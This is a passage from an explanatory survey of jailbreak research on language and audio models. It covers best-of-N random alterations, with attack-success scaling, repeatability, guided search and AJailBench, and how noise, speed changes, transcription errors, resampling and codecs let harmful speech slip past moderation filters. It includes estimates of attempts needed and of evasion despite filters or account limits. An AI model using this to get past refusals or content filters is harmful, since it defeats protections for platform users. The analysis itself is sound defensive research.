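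The power law is surprising because if every request had the same p, the share still unbroken would shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request does follow the exponential formula. The average falls more slowly because p varies between requests. Easy requests succeed early, so the ones that remain are increasingly those with a tiny p.

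Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. For the evenly spread clips in the first table, b = 1, and the share of failures falls roughly tenfold, from 16% at 100 attempts to 1.7% at 1,000. Success on the text model Llama 3 8B instead rose faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average down.

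A good fit doesn't guarantee that success will eventually reach 100%. If some requests have a p of exactly zero, the curve must level off below 100%, and its early part may not show this. A request that has not succeeded yet may still have a p above zero. With p = 1%, for example, a request has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

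In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this second mistake matters. They made random letter changes to 159 written requests to GPT-4.1-mini and used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. Treating the survivors as p = 0 gave a prediction of 77%, but the true figure was 93%. When they instead assumed that p varies smoothly between requests, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the prediction was 89%.

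The same paper also compares the random changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that gets past a model's refusals. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th and reached a 93% success rate at 1,000 attempts, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore rank two threats in the wrong order. Automated judges graded these answers, so some of the successes may be grading errors. With a different judge, the rates were 89% and 72%.

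### Lucky answers and lucky alterations

A repeated attempt can succeed because the new alteration affects the model differently, or because generative models choose their words partly at random and may give a different answer to the same input. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered recording 500 times. Altered audio succeeded 3 times as often as unaltered audio on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so repetition alone accounted for only part of the success.

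Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. For text inputs, with up to 10,000 altered attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Without alterations, the success rate at temperature zero hardly rose over 500 attempts on most models. Alterations alone can therefore vary the responses enough for repeated attempts to succeed. Temperature mattered more for audio. The researchers suggest this may be because filtering the input removes part of each alteration before it reaches the model.

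Success was hard to reproduce. When the researchers sent each successful audio file to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times, the files drew a harmful answer 15% of the time on average, and half of them did so no more than about 2% of the time. They had first succeeded partly by luck, as expected, since they were chosen because they had worked once.

Tiny changes also affected the success rate. Recreating a file with the same alteration produced a recording that sounded identical but had slightly different samples, and the rate fell from 14.6% to 9.7%. Speeding up the original by 10% before applying the alteration cut the rate to about a tenth.

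No alteration worked on most requests. The researchers applied 480 random combinations of changes to all the requests, and none succeeded on more than 4% of them with either Gemini model. Combinations they built by hand from the most promising single changes succeeded on at most 5% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A statistical model trained to predict which altered requests would succeed scored at most 0.68, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

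This helps developers because an attacker can't find one setting and reuse it on everything. But it also means developers have no particular alteration to detect and block.

### Letting the answers guide the search

An attacker could also use the model's previous answers to choose each alteration, which would make the result an optimised perturbation rather than a random one. Hughes and colleagues tried this while looking for a single combination of alterations that would work on many requests. One method built the combination step by step, each time adding the change that helped most. This raised the success rate on the 60 requests used in the search but not on others. An evolutionary search made no steady progress.

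The poor repeatability may be part of the reason. An alteration that works 2% of the time succeeds about once in 50 answers, so a search that counts successes can barely distinguish a better alteration from a lucky one.

In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for a separate alteration for each clip. They guided the search with a more informative signal, the similarity of the model's answer to a standard refusal. The search combined seven kinds of change, including changes to pitch and speed, brief cuts and background sounds. Their benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 jailbreak prompts read by synthetic voices.

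The table gives two measures of success before and after the search, both as percentages. The first is the share of answers without a refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I can't". The second is the share of answers that a GPT-4o-based judge decided broke the rules.

| Model | No refusal phrase, before | No refusal phrase, after | Harmful answer, before | Harmful answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 |
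| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 | 52.6 | 66.4 | 53.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 24.9 |

All five models refused less often after the search, but they also gave fewer harmful answers. The most likely explanation is that the models misinterpreted the altered audio, so they may have given harmless, irrelevant replies that contained no refusal phrase. The judge's relevance scores fell for every model, which fits this explanation, but its separate toxicity scores rose for four of the five, which counts against it.

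The study's measures are questionable. Before the search, four models had more answers that the judge rated harmful than answers without a refusal phrase. The study also gives GPT-4o's original success rate as 19.0% in one place and 23.5% in another.

Song and colleagues made more effort than most to keep the words intelligible. Three students rated 150 altered clips, and the researchers used the ratings to limit how far the search could go. But they based the limit on a level of distortion at which most clips were already hard to understand. They then kept the number of combined changes below that level and checked the final clips by hand. AJailBench also does not compare the guided search with purely random alterations over the same number of attempts, so it does not show how much guiding the search helped.

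### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 7,200-attempt audio test on current commercial models. The closest recent work, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open models with 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The unaltered requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. With repeated random changes to the recording, such as noise, echo and altered speed, at least one attempt succeeded for 22.3% of requests.

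Varying the voice instead gave 45.8%. This method changed the speaker's age, gender, emotion and accent, and sometimes the language. Translation replaces all the words, so the 45.8% is weak evidence about content-preserving changes. The 22.3% is more relevant, but there is no matching figure for sending unaltered requests repeatedly, so some of the rise from 7.1% may come from repetition alone, as it did in the 2024 experiment.

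Other models have been tested with only a single attempt per prompt, which doesn't establish how often repeated attempts would succeed. On a set of spoken jailbreak prompts, *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio-language models, found a refusal rate of 99.4% for the December 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio and 53.3% for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o Audio's failure rate of 0.6% on one attempt could mean an attack success rate anywhere from 0.6% to 45% after 100 attempts, depending on how evenly the failures are spread over the prompts.

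### From refusals to filters

Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, since someone trying to misuse the model would do the same. Their results therefore apply only to the model's refusals. Attacks are harder when an operator keeps a filter on, because the same attempt must both pass the filter and get a harmful answer. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening, an attacker would need about 770 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 23 without the filter. The two may not be independent, though, because noise can hide a request from both the filter and the model.

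Feng, Liang and colleagues did test a filter. They put VoiceSHIELD, the speech classifier from Ranjan and colleagues, in front of the ten models.

| Method | No filter | With VoiceSHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered requests | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Repeated changes to the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Repeated changes of voice, accent or language | 45.8% | 44.1% |

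The filter stopped nearly all the successful jailbreak prompts but few of the repeated random changes. Many of the altered clips might have passed without any alteration, because the filter also let through more than half of the unaltered requests that the models answered harmfully. It raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 30.7%, a large increase for so little protection. Instructing the models to be cautious worked better, reducing the success rate of altered recordings to 2.2%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests. The filter results cover one small filter and do not give its miss rate.

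Unlike a generative model, many moderation classifiers give the same clip the same score every time, so only a new alteration gives the clip another chance of passing. The results at temperature zero suggest that new alterations may be enough, but how much they help also depends on the clip's original score. Suppose a filter flags clips that score above 0.5, and random alterations raise or lower a clip's score by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A clip that originally scored 0.6 has a 16% chance of passing on each attempt and an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten. A clip that scored 0.95 has only about a 0.3% chance over 1,000 attempts. Repeated attempts would therefore get many borderline clips past the filter but very few of the clear cases, much like the set in which half the clips had p = 0.

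Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and an occasional alteration may lower a score sharply. A tester could check this by altering each flagged clip several hundred times and recording the scores.

Having people check that the altered audio is still intelligible matters more when testing a filter than when testing whether a model refuses. A model that gives detailed harmful instructions must have recovered the request from the sound, which is some evidence that the words were still intelligible. A filter may miss a clip because the alteration destroyed the words, and among hundreds of random alterations, the few severe enough to do that are the most likely to produce a miss.

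An attacker also needs a way to recognise success, which in the refusal experiments was the harmful answer itself. Someone who uploads a clip can see whether it stays up, but a player in voice chat may learn of a flag only through a later penalty. Hiding the filter's decision makes a guided search much harder. It is less useful against blind repetition, since a player who shouts an insult in ten different ways doesn't need to know which version the filter missed.

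Failed attempts also leave a record. With p = 3%, an attacker is flagged an average of 32 times before the first clip passes. If the operator suspends an account after five flags, the chance of success falls to 14% per account. Attackers can open new accounts, so the limit makes repeated attempts harder but doesn't prevent them. The refusal experiments had no such limit.

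## How transcription errors reach the text filter

If noise turns "clown" into "crown", a transcription-based filter can let the insult through even though its text classifier labels the transcript correctly. Researchers have measured in detail how often noise and speed changes cause wrong words, but they have rarely checked what a filter does with the resulting transcript.

### From a blurred sound to a missed insult

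Suppose the player says "Nobody wants you here, you clown" next to a loud fan. An "l" and an "r" differ mostly in one fairly weak band of energy on the spectrogram, and the fan noise partly covers it. The recogniser's encoder then produces vectors that fit "clown" and "crown" about equally well. The decoder, which writes the text, gives each possible next word a probability and usually writes the most probable one. If "crown" is slightly more probable, an ordinary transcript doesn't show that the choice was close.

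Speeding up a voice causes errors by leaving the recogniser less audio for each sound. At 1.5 times the normal speed, a 60-millisecond consonant lasts only 40 milliseconds, so it fills about four of the recogniser's frames instead of six. Some software also raises the pitch when it speeds up a clip.

With either kind of error, a word list that depends on "clown" misses the insult, but a trained classifier may still detect it from the rest of the sentence.

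### A simple model of misses

Suppose a filter flags a clip only if the recogniser gets k particular words right, and the recogniser gets each of them wrong with probability w, independently of the others. All k words are right with probability (1 − w)ᵏ, so the filter misses the clip with probability

1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

For a classifier that needs the words "nobody wants you", k is 3. The word error rate can serve as a rough value for w.

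| Words the filter needs | w = 5% | w = 18% | w = 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 45% | 59% |
| 5 | 23% | 63% | 78% |

The last two columns match a real measurement. *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) found that speeding up one Australian speaker's voice by half raised the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service from 18% to 26%. With k = 3, this 8-point increase would raise misses by about 14.

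These percentages include clips that the filter would have missed at normal speed, so they are not miss rates. If speeding up the speech keeps all the original word errors and adds new ones, the filter catches 55% of clips at normal speed and 41% at the faster speed, a miss rate of about 27%.

The filter can detect some violations from any one of several words. If a clip contains two swear words and either is enough to flag it, the filter misses the clip only when the recogniser gets both wrong. The probability of a miss is then w², which rises from 3% to 7% for the same change in speed.

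### Where the model fails

Word errors are not independent, because a passing lorry or a bad microphone often ruins several neighbouring words at once. At one extreme, the recogniser gets every word wrong in 18% of clips and none wrong in the rest. The word error rate is still 18%, but the filter misses only 18% of clips, however many words it needs. At the other extreme, each clip has at most one of its three necessary words wrong, and the filter misses 54% of clips. The same word error rate can therefore produce a threefold difference in misses, and the formula's 45% lies between the two extremes.

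Recognisers sometimes make a very large number of errors in one clip. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study that used recognisers to judge noise-removal software, found that Whisper can get stuck repeating a phrase. The study reports word accuracy as low as −2,061%, or about 22 errors for every word spoken. A few clips like this can raise the average word error rate a lot while changing only a few of a filter's decisions.

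The word error rate also gives every word the same weight. When Jin and colleagues sorted the errors of the smallest Whisper model, grammatical words such as "the" accounted for 29% of them and fillers such as "um" for 16%. Most of these errors would make no difference to a filter. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) notes that even writing "um" where the reference transcript has "umm" counts as an error.

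Error rates are higher for rarer words. Jin and colleagues report an average error rate of 45.8% for technical terms and 7.6% for grammatical words. Their raw counts give a smaller gap, with 35 errors in 117 appearances (30%) against 62 in 966 (6%), probably because the published averages weight each distinct word equally. A new slur or gaming slang term is probably more like a technical term than like "the", since the recogniser will have had few examples of it in training. For such words, the overall word error rate is probably too low a value for w.

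Two recent benchmarks score important words separately. *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026) notes that recognisers with very similar word error rates can differ substantially on the words that make a transcript useful. *KeyASRBench* (2026) scores whole key phrases. For moderation, the equivalent measure would be the share of offensive phrases that reach the transcript intact.

Extra words can also distort the word error rate. They seldom remove an insult from the transcript, although an extra word in the middle of a phrase can stop a word list from matching that phrase. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, extra words were the largest source of error in nine of 13 sets of results. One version of Whisper had an error rate of 8.3% on quiet English recordings and about 6.5% on recordings with a fan running. Missing and extra words were less common with the fan, but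 wrong words rose from 3.2% to 4.2%. The two sets of recordings may have differed in other ways, so the fan isn't necessarily the cause. An operator who compared only the total error rates would conclude that the noisy transcripts were better, even though they contained more wrong words, the kind of error that can turn "clown" into "crown".

### How much noise and speed change transcripts

PAREDA contains 3.9 hours of people discussing research papers. Jin and colleagues used only one speaker for each accent, so the results for "Australian" and "Indian" English each come from a single person. The table gives word error rates as percentages. Phi-4 is a Microsoft model that accepts audio, and CrisperWhisper is a version of Whisper for verbatim transcripts.

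| Recogniser and speaker | Normal | 1.5 times the speed | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper service, Australian | 18.2 | 26.0 | 22.5 |
| Whisper service, Indian | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Phi-4, Australian | 8.6 | 20.8 | 14.1 |
| Phi-4, Indian | 9.0 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| CrisperWhisper, Australian | 5.1 | 25.6 | 10.9 |
| CrisperWhisper, Indian | 4.1 | 17.1 | 9.5 |

Speed raised error rates more than noise did in every row, and it nearly erased the differences between recognisers on the Australian speaker. CrisperWhisper's advantage at normal speed may be partly artificial, because the researchers produced the reference transcripts by correcting its output. In the simple model with three necessary words, the increase in CrisperWhisper's error rate from 5% to 26% would raise misses from about 15% to 59%.

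The researchers call the white noise "-10dB", which leaves its strength unclear. If this were a signal-to-noise ratio, the noise would have ten times the power of the speech, and such low error rates would be surprising. The figure may instead be a volume setting, in which case the noise results can't be compared with those of other studies.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise at standard signal-to-noise ratios to 272 acted medical consultations and transcribed them with the largest Whisper model. Office, cafeteria and traffic noise raised the word error rate from 16.5% to 17.3% at 15 dB, 18.0% at 10 dB and 20.6% at 5 dB. Recordings of other people talking raised it much more, to 54.7% at 5 dB. The recogniser can't easily separate the voice it should transcribe from the others, and it may write down words from the background.

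Small recognisers show the same pattern. *Oído* (2026) reports that, for recognisers running on a $5 chip, car noise at 5 dB added less than 0.3 points to the word error rate, while cafeteria noise with competing speech added 4.7 to 6.0. Readers therefore can't estimate the likely damage well from a signal-to-noise ratio unless the tester also reports the kind of noise.

In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), white noise at 10 to 15 dB raised the error rate from 8% to 31%, a clear exception to the finding that steady noise does little harm. These recordings already had echo, and the combination may be worse than either alone. White noise also has more energy at high frequencies than most traffic or office noise, so it covers more of the sounds that distinguish consonants. Testers usually apply one change at a time, but a player in a bare room with a fan has both echo and noise.

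The size of the recogniser also affects how much echo harms transcription. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) found that echo added 15.5 percentage points to the error rate of the smallest Whisper model and 2.3 to that of the largest. Even without echo, the models had error rates of 29% to 55%, far above Whisper's usual rate on clean speech, so the recordings or the scoring were probably unusual.

### Fluent words that nobody said

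A recogniser has to combine two kinds of evidence: how well each word fits the sound, and how likely the word is in its context. The second is the language prior. In its simplest form,

probability of the words given the sound ∝ probability of the sound given the words × probability of the words

Suppose that in a clear recording the sound fits a new slang insult 20 times as well as a common harmless word, but the prior makes the harmless word five times as likely. Combining the two favours the insult by 4 to 1. If noise reduces the first ratio from 20 to 2, the result favours the harmless word by 5 to 2, though a listener who knows the slang would still hear the insult. Modern recognisers learn both kinds of evidence together rather than separately, but the prior has a similar effect. The prior can also protect a filter, since a common insult in a hostile sentence may be more probable than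 any harmless word that sounds like it.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine recognisers with different kinds of prior. Wav2Vec2 converts sound to letters without a language model. Whisper's decoder learns from its training transcripts which words tend to follow one another. Five newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, pass the encoded sound to a language model already trained on text. The table gives percentage word error rates on recordings of people reading set sentences into phones.

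| Recogniser | Unaltered | Noise as loud as the speech | Strong echo | 30% of the sound removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 32.2 | – | 35.0 | 58.9 |
| Whisper, largest model | 7.8 | 12.1 | 8.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR, larger model | 4.7 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 33.9 |

The recognisers with language priors handled echo very well and loud noise fairly well. The priors may not be the only reason, because the models also had different training data, and Wav2Vec2 was trained on audiobooks. Removing chunks of sound was by far the most harmful change, but it doesn't preserve the content if it removes whole words that a listener couldn't hear either.

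The averages hide differences between speakers. On another set of recordings, noise at 10 dB raised Qwen3-ASR's error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for people with Indian accents, while the rate for Canadians fell from 4.6% to 3.9%. A filter tested mainly on North American voices could therefore seem more robust than it is for other users.

When part of the sound was missing, some recognisers filled the gap with extra words. With 30% of the sound removed, the smallest Whisper model in the study added 51,797 words, 86% of them in repeated phrases. The larger Qwen3-ASR model, which has a language-model decoder, added 1,353 words, 3% of them repetitions. But such a decoder didn't always prevent repetition. Repetitions made up about half of the extra words in the two Granite models, which compress the sound heavily before passing it to the language model.

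A plausible but wrong sentence is harder to detect than a loop. The largest Whisper model transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens" from an unaltered recording of a speaker with an Indian accent. The second sentence contains nothing that a text classifier could use to detect the error. Wav2Vec2 makes more errors, but many of them are misspelt fragments, which are at least a sign that something went wrong.

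A long silence can also cause a transcription model to add invented text, even though it removes no words. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silences into the recordings, the largest Whisper model's error rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to as much as 30.4%. Extra words accounted for nearly all of the increase. The transcripts may still have contained the original words, so a filter might have missed few of them, but the extra words could have caused false alarms. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and others in which about 1% of Whisper's outputs contained invented text, and 38% of those inventions were harmful.

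The language prior does not explain every word that a recogniser writes without support in the sound. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced spoken numbers in public test recordings and checked whether 11 recognisers still wrote them. The best-scoring recognisers restored the exact number up to about 40% of the time. To separate the causes, the researchers compared the probability of the missing words when the rest of the recording was present with their probability when the whole recording was silenced. Any increase in the first case must come from the remaining sound, not the surrounding text.

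For several recognisers, the remaining sound made the missing number more likely in the original recordings and in copies of those speakers' voices, but had little effect when a generic voice read the same sentences. Lebryk and colleagues conclude that these recognisers had learned to respond to the voices and acoustics of particular test sets. In a related effect, some still reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts after the researchers added noise or echo. Tests that add noise to well-known public recordings may therefore underestimate how many errors the same noise would cause in a live voice chat.

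### Classifying damaged transcripts

PAREDA, *Oído* and the study by Ginjala and colleagues measured only transcription, so none of them gives a filter's miss rate. MTAM measured the decisions of moderation services but not the word error rates of the transcripts behind them. Ranjan and colleagues claim that transcription errors directly reduce moderation accuracy and cite typical word error rates of 8–12% on noisy speech, but they did not measure the effect on a filter.

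Bell and colleagues measured the effect of transcription errors on ordinary recordings and found that correcting the transcripts barely improved detection. One of their detectors was a word list, which can't use context to recover a lost word, so many of the errors probably fell on words that didn't matter for detection. But the researchers did not alter the clips, and noise might produce different kinds of errors.

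Context helps a classifier tolerate transcription errors in tasks that resemble moderation. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* includes a test in which systems classified sentences as positive or negative despite loud background chatter. A Whisper-based system lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, while Google's Gemini, working directly from the audio, lost 10.2. Gemini was the more accurate of the two on clean speech, so a buyer who tested only clean recordings would have chosen the worse system for noisy ones.

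*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) tested a classifier that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in transcripts. It was 88% accurate both on human transcripts and on machine transcripts with a word error rate of 33.9%, but it classified eight of the 48 people differently depending on which transcript it was given. The new mistakes and the new correct answers must have cancelled out, as they nearly did for the disguised Chinese comments.

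Small changes to a transcript can also do a lot of harm. Jiang and colleagues had a language model turn each transcript into a medical note, and a second model graded the notes against facts that physicians had checked. At 15 dB, steady noise added only 0.7 points to the word error rate, but the share of notes graded unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. One transcript lost the "don't" from a patient's statement that they didn't see a rash, and in another, "two hours" of pain became "two days".

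At this noise level, the notes contained about 2.7 new factual errors for each additional word error. This is possible partly because the word error rate reflects only the net change. If noise fixes one wrong "the" and removes one "not", the total stays the same. Some of the increase may also come from the language model, which can write a different note after even a harmless change in wording.

The danger for a moderation filter is probably smaller than this result suggests. The consultations lasted over 11 minutes on average, and one serious error anywhere could make a note unsafe, whereas a filter makes a simpler decision about a much shorter clip. Dropping "not" still matters, because it can reverse the meaning of a threat or a denial. If the recogniser drops "not" from "I'm not going to hurt you", the filter would raise a false alarm, and if it wrongly adds "not" to a real threat, the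 threat would be hidden.

*DecisionTraceBench* (2026) gives another reason not to infer the filter's misses from word errors. It scores how well a system follows decisions through a group conversation. One kind of noise raised the word error rate by 2.5 points and lowered the score from 12.4% to 7.9%. Another raised the error rate by 7.8 points but lowered the score only to 10.2%. The scores are so low that chance may explain part of the difference, but they don't support the idea that more word errors always mean more lost information.

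Halama, Połys and Domańska (2025) designed a test closer to moderation, because it measures the classifier's decision and not just the transcription. They turned labelled offensive posts from social media into synthetic speech, added simulated noise, and compared how well language models classified transcripts of different quality. The test's main weakness, as in MTAM, is its use of synthetic speech.

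### AudioGuard

An operator can also train the text classifier on faulty transcripts. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, did this as part of a system that combines transcription with direct classification. It processes each clip along two paths at once:

- SoundGuard, a direct audio classifier, scores the voice and other sounds. It checks for a child's voice, the voices of over 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire or screams.
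- ContentGuard transcribes the clip with the largest Whisper model. A small language model called TextGuard then labels the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of violation, such as harassment or fraud.

A set of rules combines the scores, and operators can change the rules without retraining either model. One rule might block a clip if SoundGuard's score for a public figure's voice and TextGuard's score for misinformation both reach their thresholds. A transcription error can keep TextGuard's score below its threshold, so the rule doesn't block the clip even if SoundGuard identifies the voice correctly.

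To prepare TextGuard for faulty transcripts, the researchers had software read training texts aloud and a recogniser transcribe the result. They then trained TextGuard on the transcripts, which had wrong words and missing punctuation. This raised its average accuracy on two sets of spoken clips from 91.7% to 94.8%, removing over a third of its errors. However, both the training and the test used synthetic speech, so the training may not have included the errors that a noisy room or a fast speaker would cause.

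The researchers tested the system mainly on AudioSafetyBench, their own collection of 13,535 English clips, some of which were also translated into 16 other languages. They compared it with audio-language models given written instructions to judge the clips. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. The company ElevenLabs sells synthetic voices.

| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
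| Speech, voice and content both correct | 83.2 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| Speech, content only | 93.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| Harmful sounds without speech | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| ElevenLabs clips, voice and content both correct | 89.0 | 73.2 | 40.0 |
| ElevenLabs clips, content only | 95.9 | 90.2 | 87.6 |

AudioGuard's large lead on speech came almost entirely from identifying voices. On content alone, it was only 0.2 points ahead of Gemini 3. An operator who wants to catch insults, and doesn't need to detect voices that sound like celebrities, would gain much less than the lead in the first row. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip and Gemini 3 took 3.2, but Gemini's time included sending the clip over the internet.

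The published figures also contradict each other. SoundGuard alone scored 79.0% on the ElevenLabs clips, but the complete system scored 89.0% on a test that required both the voice and the content to be correct. A combined score can't be higher than the score for either part, so the researchers must have used different clips or scoring rules for the two tests, or made a mistake.

The benchmark's results can't be used to estimate how often transcript-only filters fail, because of how the researchers chose the harmful clips. They kept a candidate only if it sounded natural, human reviewers agreed that it broke the rules, and an existing transcript-only moderation tool had failed to flag it. That tool would therefore miss every harmful clip in the collection, even if it catches nearly all harmful speech in normal use. The researchers selected clips this way to make the test difficult.

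TextGuard's results suggest that most of these clips were still recognisable from their transcripts. Using only text, TextGuard judged the content correctly 93.6% of the time. If half of the clips in that test were harmful, as in the English content set as a whole, it caught at least 87% of them. The earlier tool may have missed clips more because of its classifier or its rules than because of lost words. But TextGuard had the advantage of training on the same categories of violation that the benchmark uses.

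Finally, the researchers mixed background noise into the speech clips at random points. AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%, GPT-Audio's from 28.9% to 27.4%, and Gemini 3's from 35.7% to 35.5%. AudioGuard remained far ahead but lost the most points. Kang and colleagues do not report how loud the noise was. They also do not give separate results for the two paths, so the noise may have made TextGuard miss violations, or it may only have made it harder for SoundGuard to recognise a celebrity.

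## How resampling, compression and other processing change the results

The noise that a tester adds to a recording may differ considerably from the noise that reaches the model, because each processing step in between, such as resampling or compression, can remove a change, pass it on or make it worse. Two tests of the same moderation filter with the same added noise can therefore give different results because of a step that neither tester considered.

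### From the microphone to the model

The order of the steps varies between services, but live speech starts with capture. The microphone picks up fan noise and echo along with the voice, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies too high for the sampling rate. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, note that this filter usually starts cutting early, so a 16 kHz recording holds useful sound up to about 7 kHz, slightly below the theoretical 8 kHz. Many phones and voice-chat apps also suppress background noise, which helps with a steady fan but can also remove quiet consonants that no later step can restore. If someone alters a file in software and uploads it, the alteration doesn't go through capture.

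Most speech models take one channel, so the software has to combine the two channels of a stereo file or pick one. If both channels carry the same voice but each has its own hiss, averaging them preserves the voice while the hisses partly cancel. This halves the noise power relative to the voice, a 3 dB gain in signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging also keeps a voice that is only on one side, though at half its amplitude. Picking one channel doesn't reduce the noise and may lose such a voice altogether, which would explain much of Baidu's trouble with panned clips.

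Resampling changes the noise level in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a 48 kHz recording contains hiss spread evenly from 0 to 24 kHz, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. To convert it to 16 kHz, the software first filters out everything above 8 kHz, which removes two thirds of the noise. Nearly all the power of speech lies below 8 kHz, so the ratio of speech power to noise power triples:

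10 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 4.8 dB

Resampling raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 15 dB to 19.8 dB by removing the hiss above 8 kHz. This doesn't help the model, because the hiss below 8 kHz is as strong as before. A tester who adds hiss at 15 dB after resampling gives the model three times as much noise power as one who adds it at 15 dB before.

The gain depends on the noise, as the table shows for four sounds that all start at 15 dB.

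| Noise in the 48 kHz recording | Signal-to-noise ratio at 16 kHz |
|---|---|
| Hiss spread evenly over all frequencies | 19.8 dB |
| Other people talking, nearly all below 8 kHz | about 15 dB |
| A whistle at 10 kHz | no noise left |
| Evenly spread hiss, resampled without the filter | 15 dB |

The last row describes faulty software that simply keeps every third sample. Frequencies above 8 kHz then reappear at lower frequencies instead of disappearing, so the 10 kHz whistle would turn up at 6 kHz, in the middle of the range consonants occupy. Correct resampling can also worsen the effect of another change. Some software speeds up a voice by playing the samples faster, which raises every frequency. At 1.5 times the speed, the part of an "s" at 6 kHz moves to 9 kHz, and the resampling filter removes it.

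Resampling to 8 kHz, the rate of an ordinary phone call, would raise the figure for evenly spread hiss to 22.8 dB. The speech would still be harder to understand, because it would lose the frequencies above 4 kHz, which carry much of the difference between an "s" and an "f".

Loudness normalisation multiplies every sample by the same number to bring a clip to a standard level. This cancels a change in volume, but it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio or restore wave peaks already lost to distortion. The software usually measures speech and noise together, so the voice ends up quieter in a clip with loud noise. If the noise is as loud as the voice, the total power is double that of the voice alone, and the voice comes out 3 dB quieter than it would in a clean clip. A bass boost also raises the measured loudness, so normalisation can make the rest of the voice quieter. A model trained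 on voices at many volumes should cope with these quieter voices.

A speech detector passes on only the parts of a recording that seem to contain a voice. It should remove inserted silences, which caused the largest Whisper model to transcribe words that were never spoken in the tests by Ginjala and colleagues. It also removes noise between sentences, but not noise underneath the words. But the detector can miss a voice, perhaps because the voice is distorted or barely louder than the background. The classifier then receives nothing, so an insult gets through however robust the classifier is. Tests that feed clips straight to the classifier will not reveal these misses.

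The software next cuts long recordings into windows. With back-to-back windows of 15 seconds, the length Roblox chose, a two-second phrase that starts at a random moment has a 2 in 15 chance of being split between two windows. If neighbouring windows overlap by at least two seconds, one of them always contains the whole phrase. Changing the speed of a recording moves the cuts relative to the words, so a clip may pass because of where a cut fell rather than how the voice sounds.

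Some systems use only the beginning of a clip. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) used the first four seconds for most of the synthetic-voice detectors it tested, and repeated shorter clips until they filled that time. This is reasonable when the whole clip is either real or synthetic. A moderation classifier that worked this way would miss an insult in the fifth second, and slowing the speech would push more words past the limit.

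Codecs, the programs that compress and restore sound, can run at several points. In voice chat, the player's device compresses the sound before sending it, and a platform may compress an uploaded file again. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) lists the common formats: messaging apps use Opus for voice notes, internet calls use Opus or the older telephone format G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. Opus, AAC and MP3 save space by storing less detail where listeners are unlikely to notice. They largely remove faint high-frequency noise, but hum, chatter and changes of speed or pitch mostly survive.

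The fewer bits per second a codec uses, the more it distorts speech, so compression alters a clip even before anyone adds noise. In the tests by Nafez and colleagues, a low-bitrate phone codec harmed ordinary recognisers more than background babble did.

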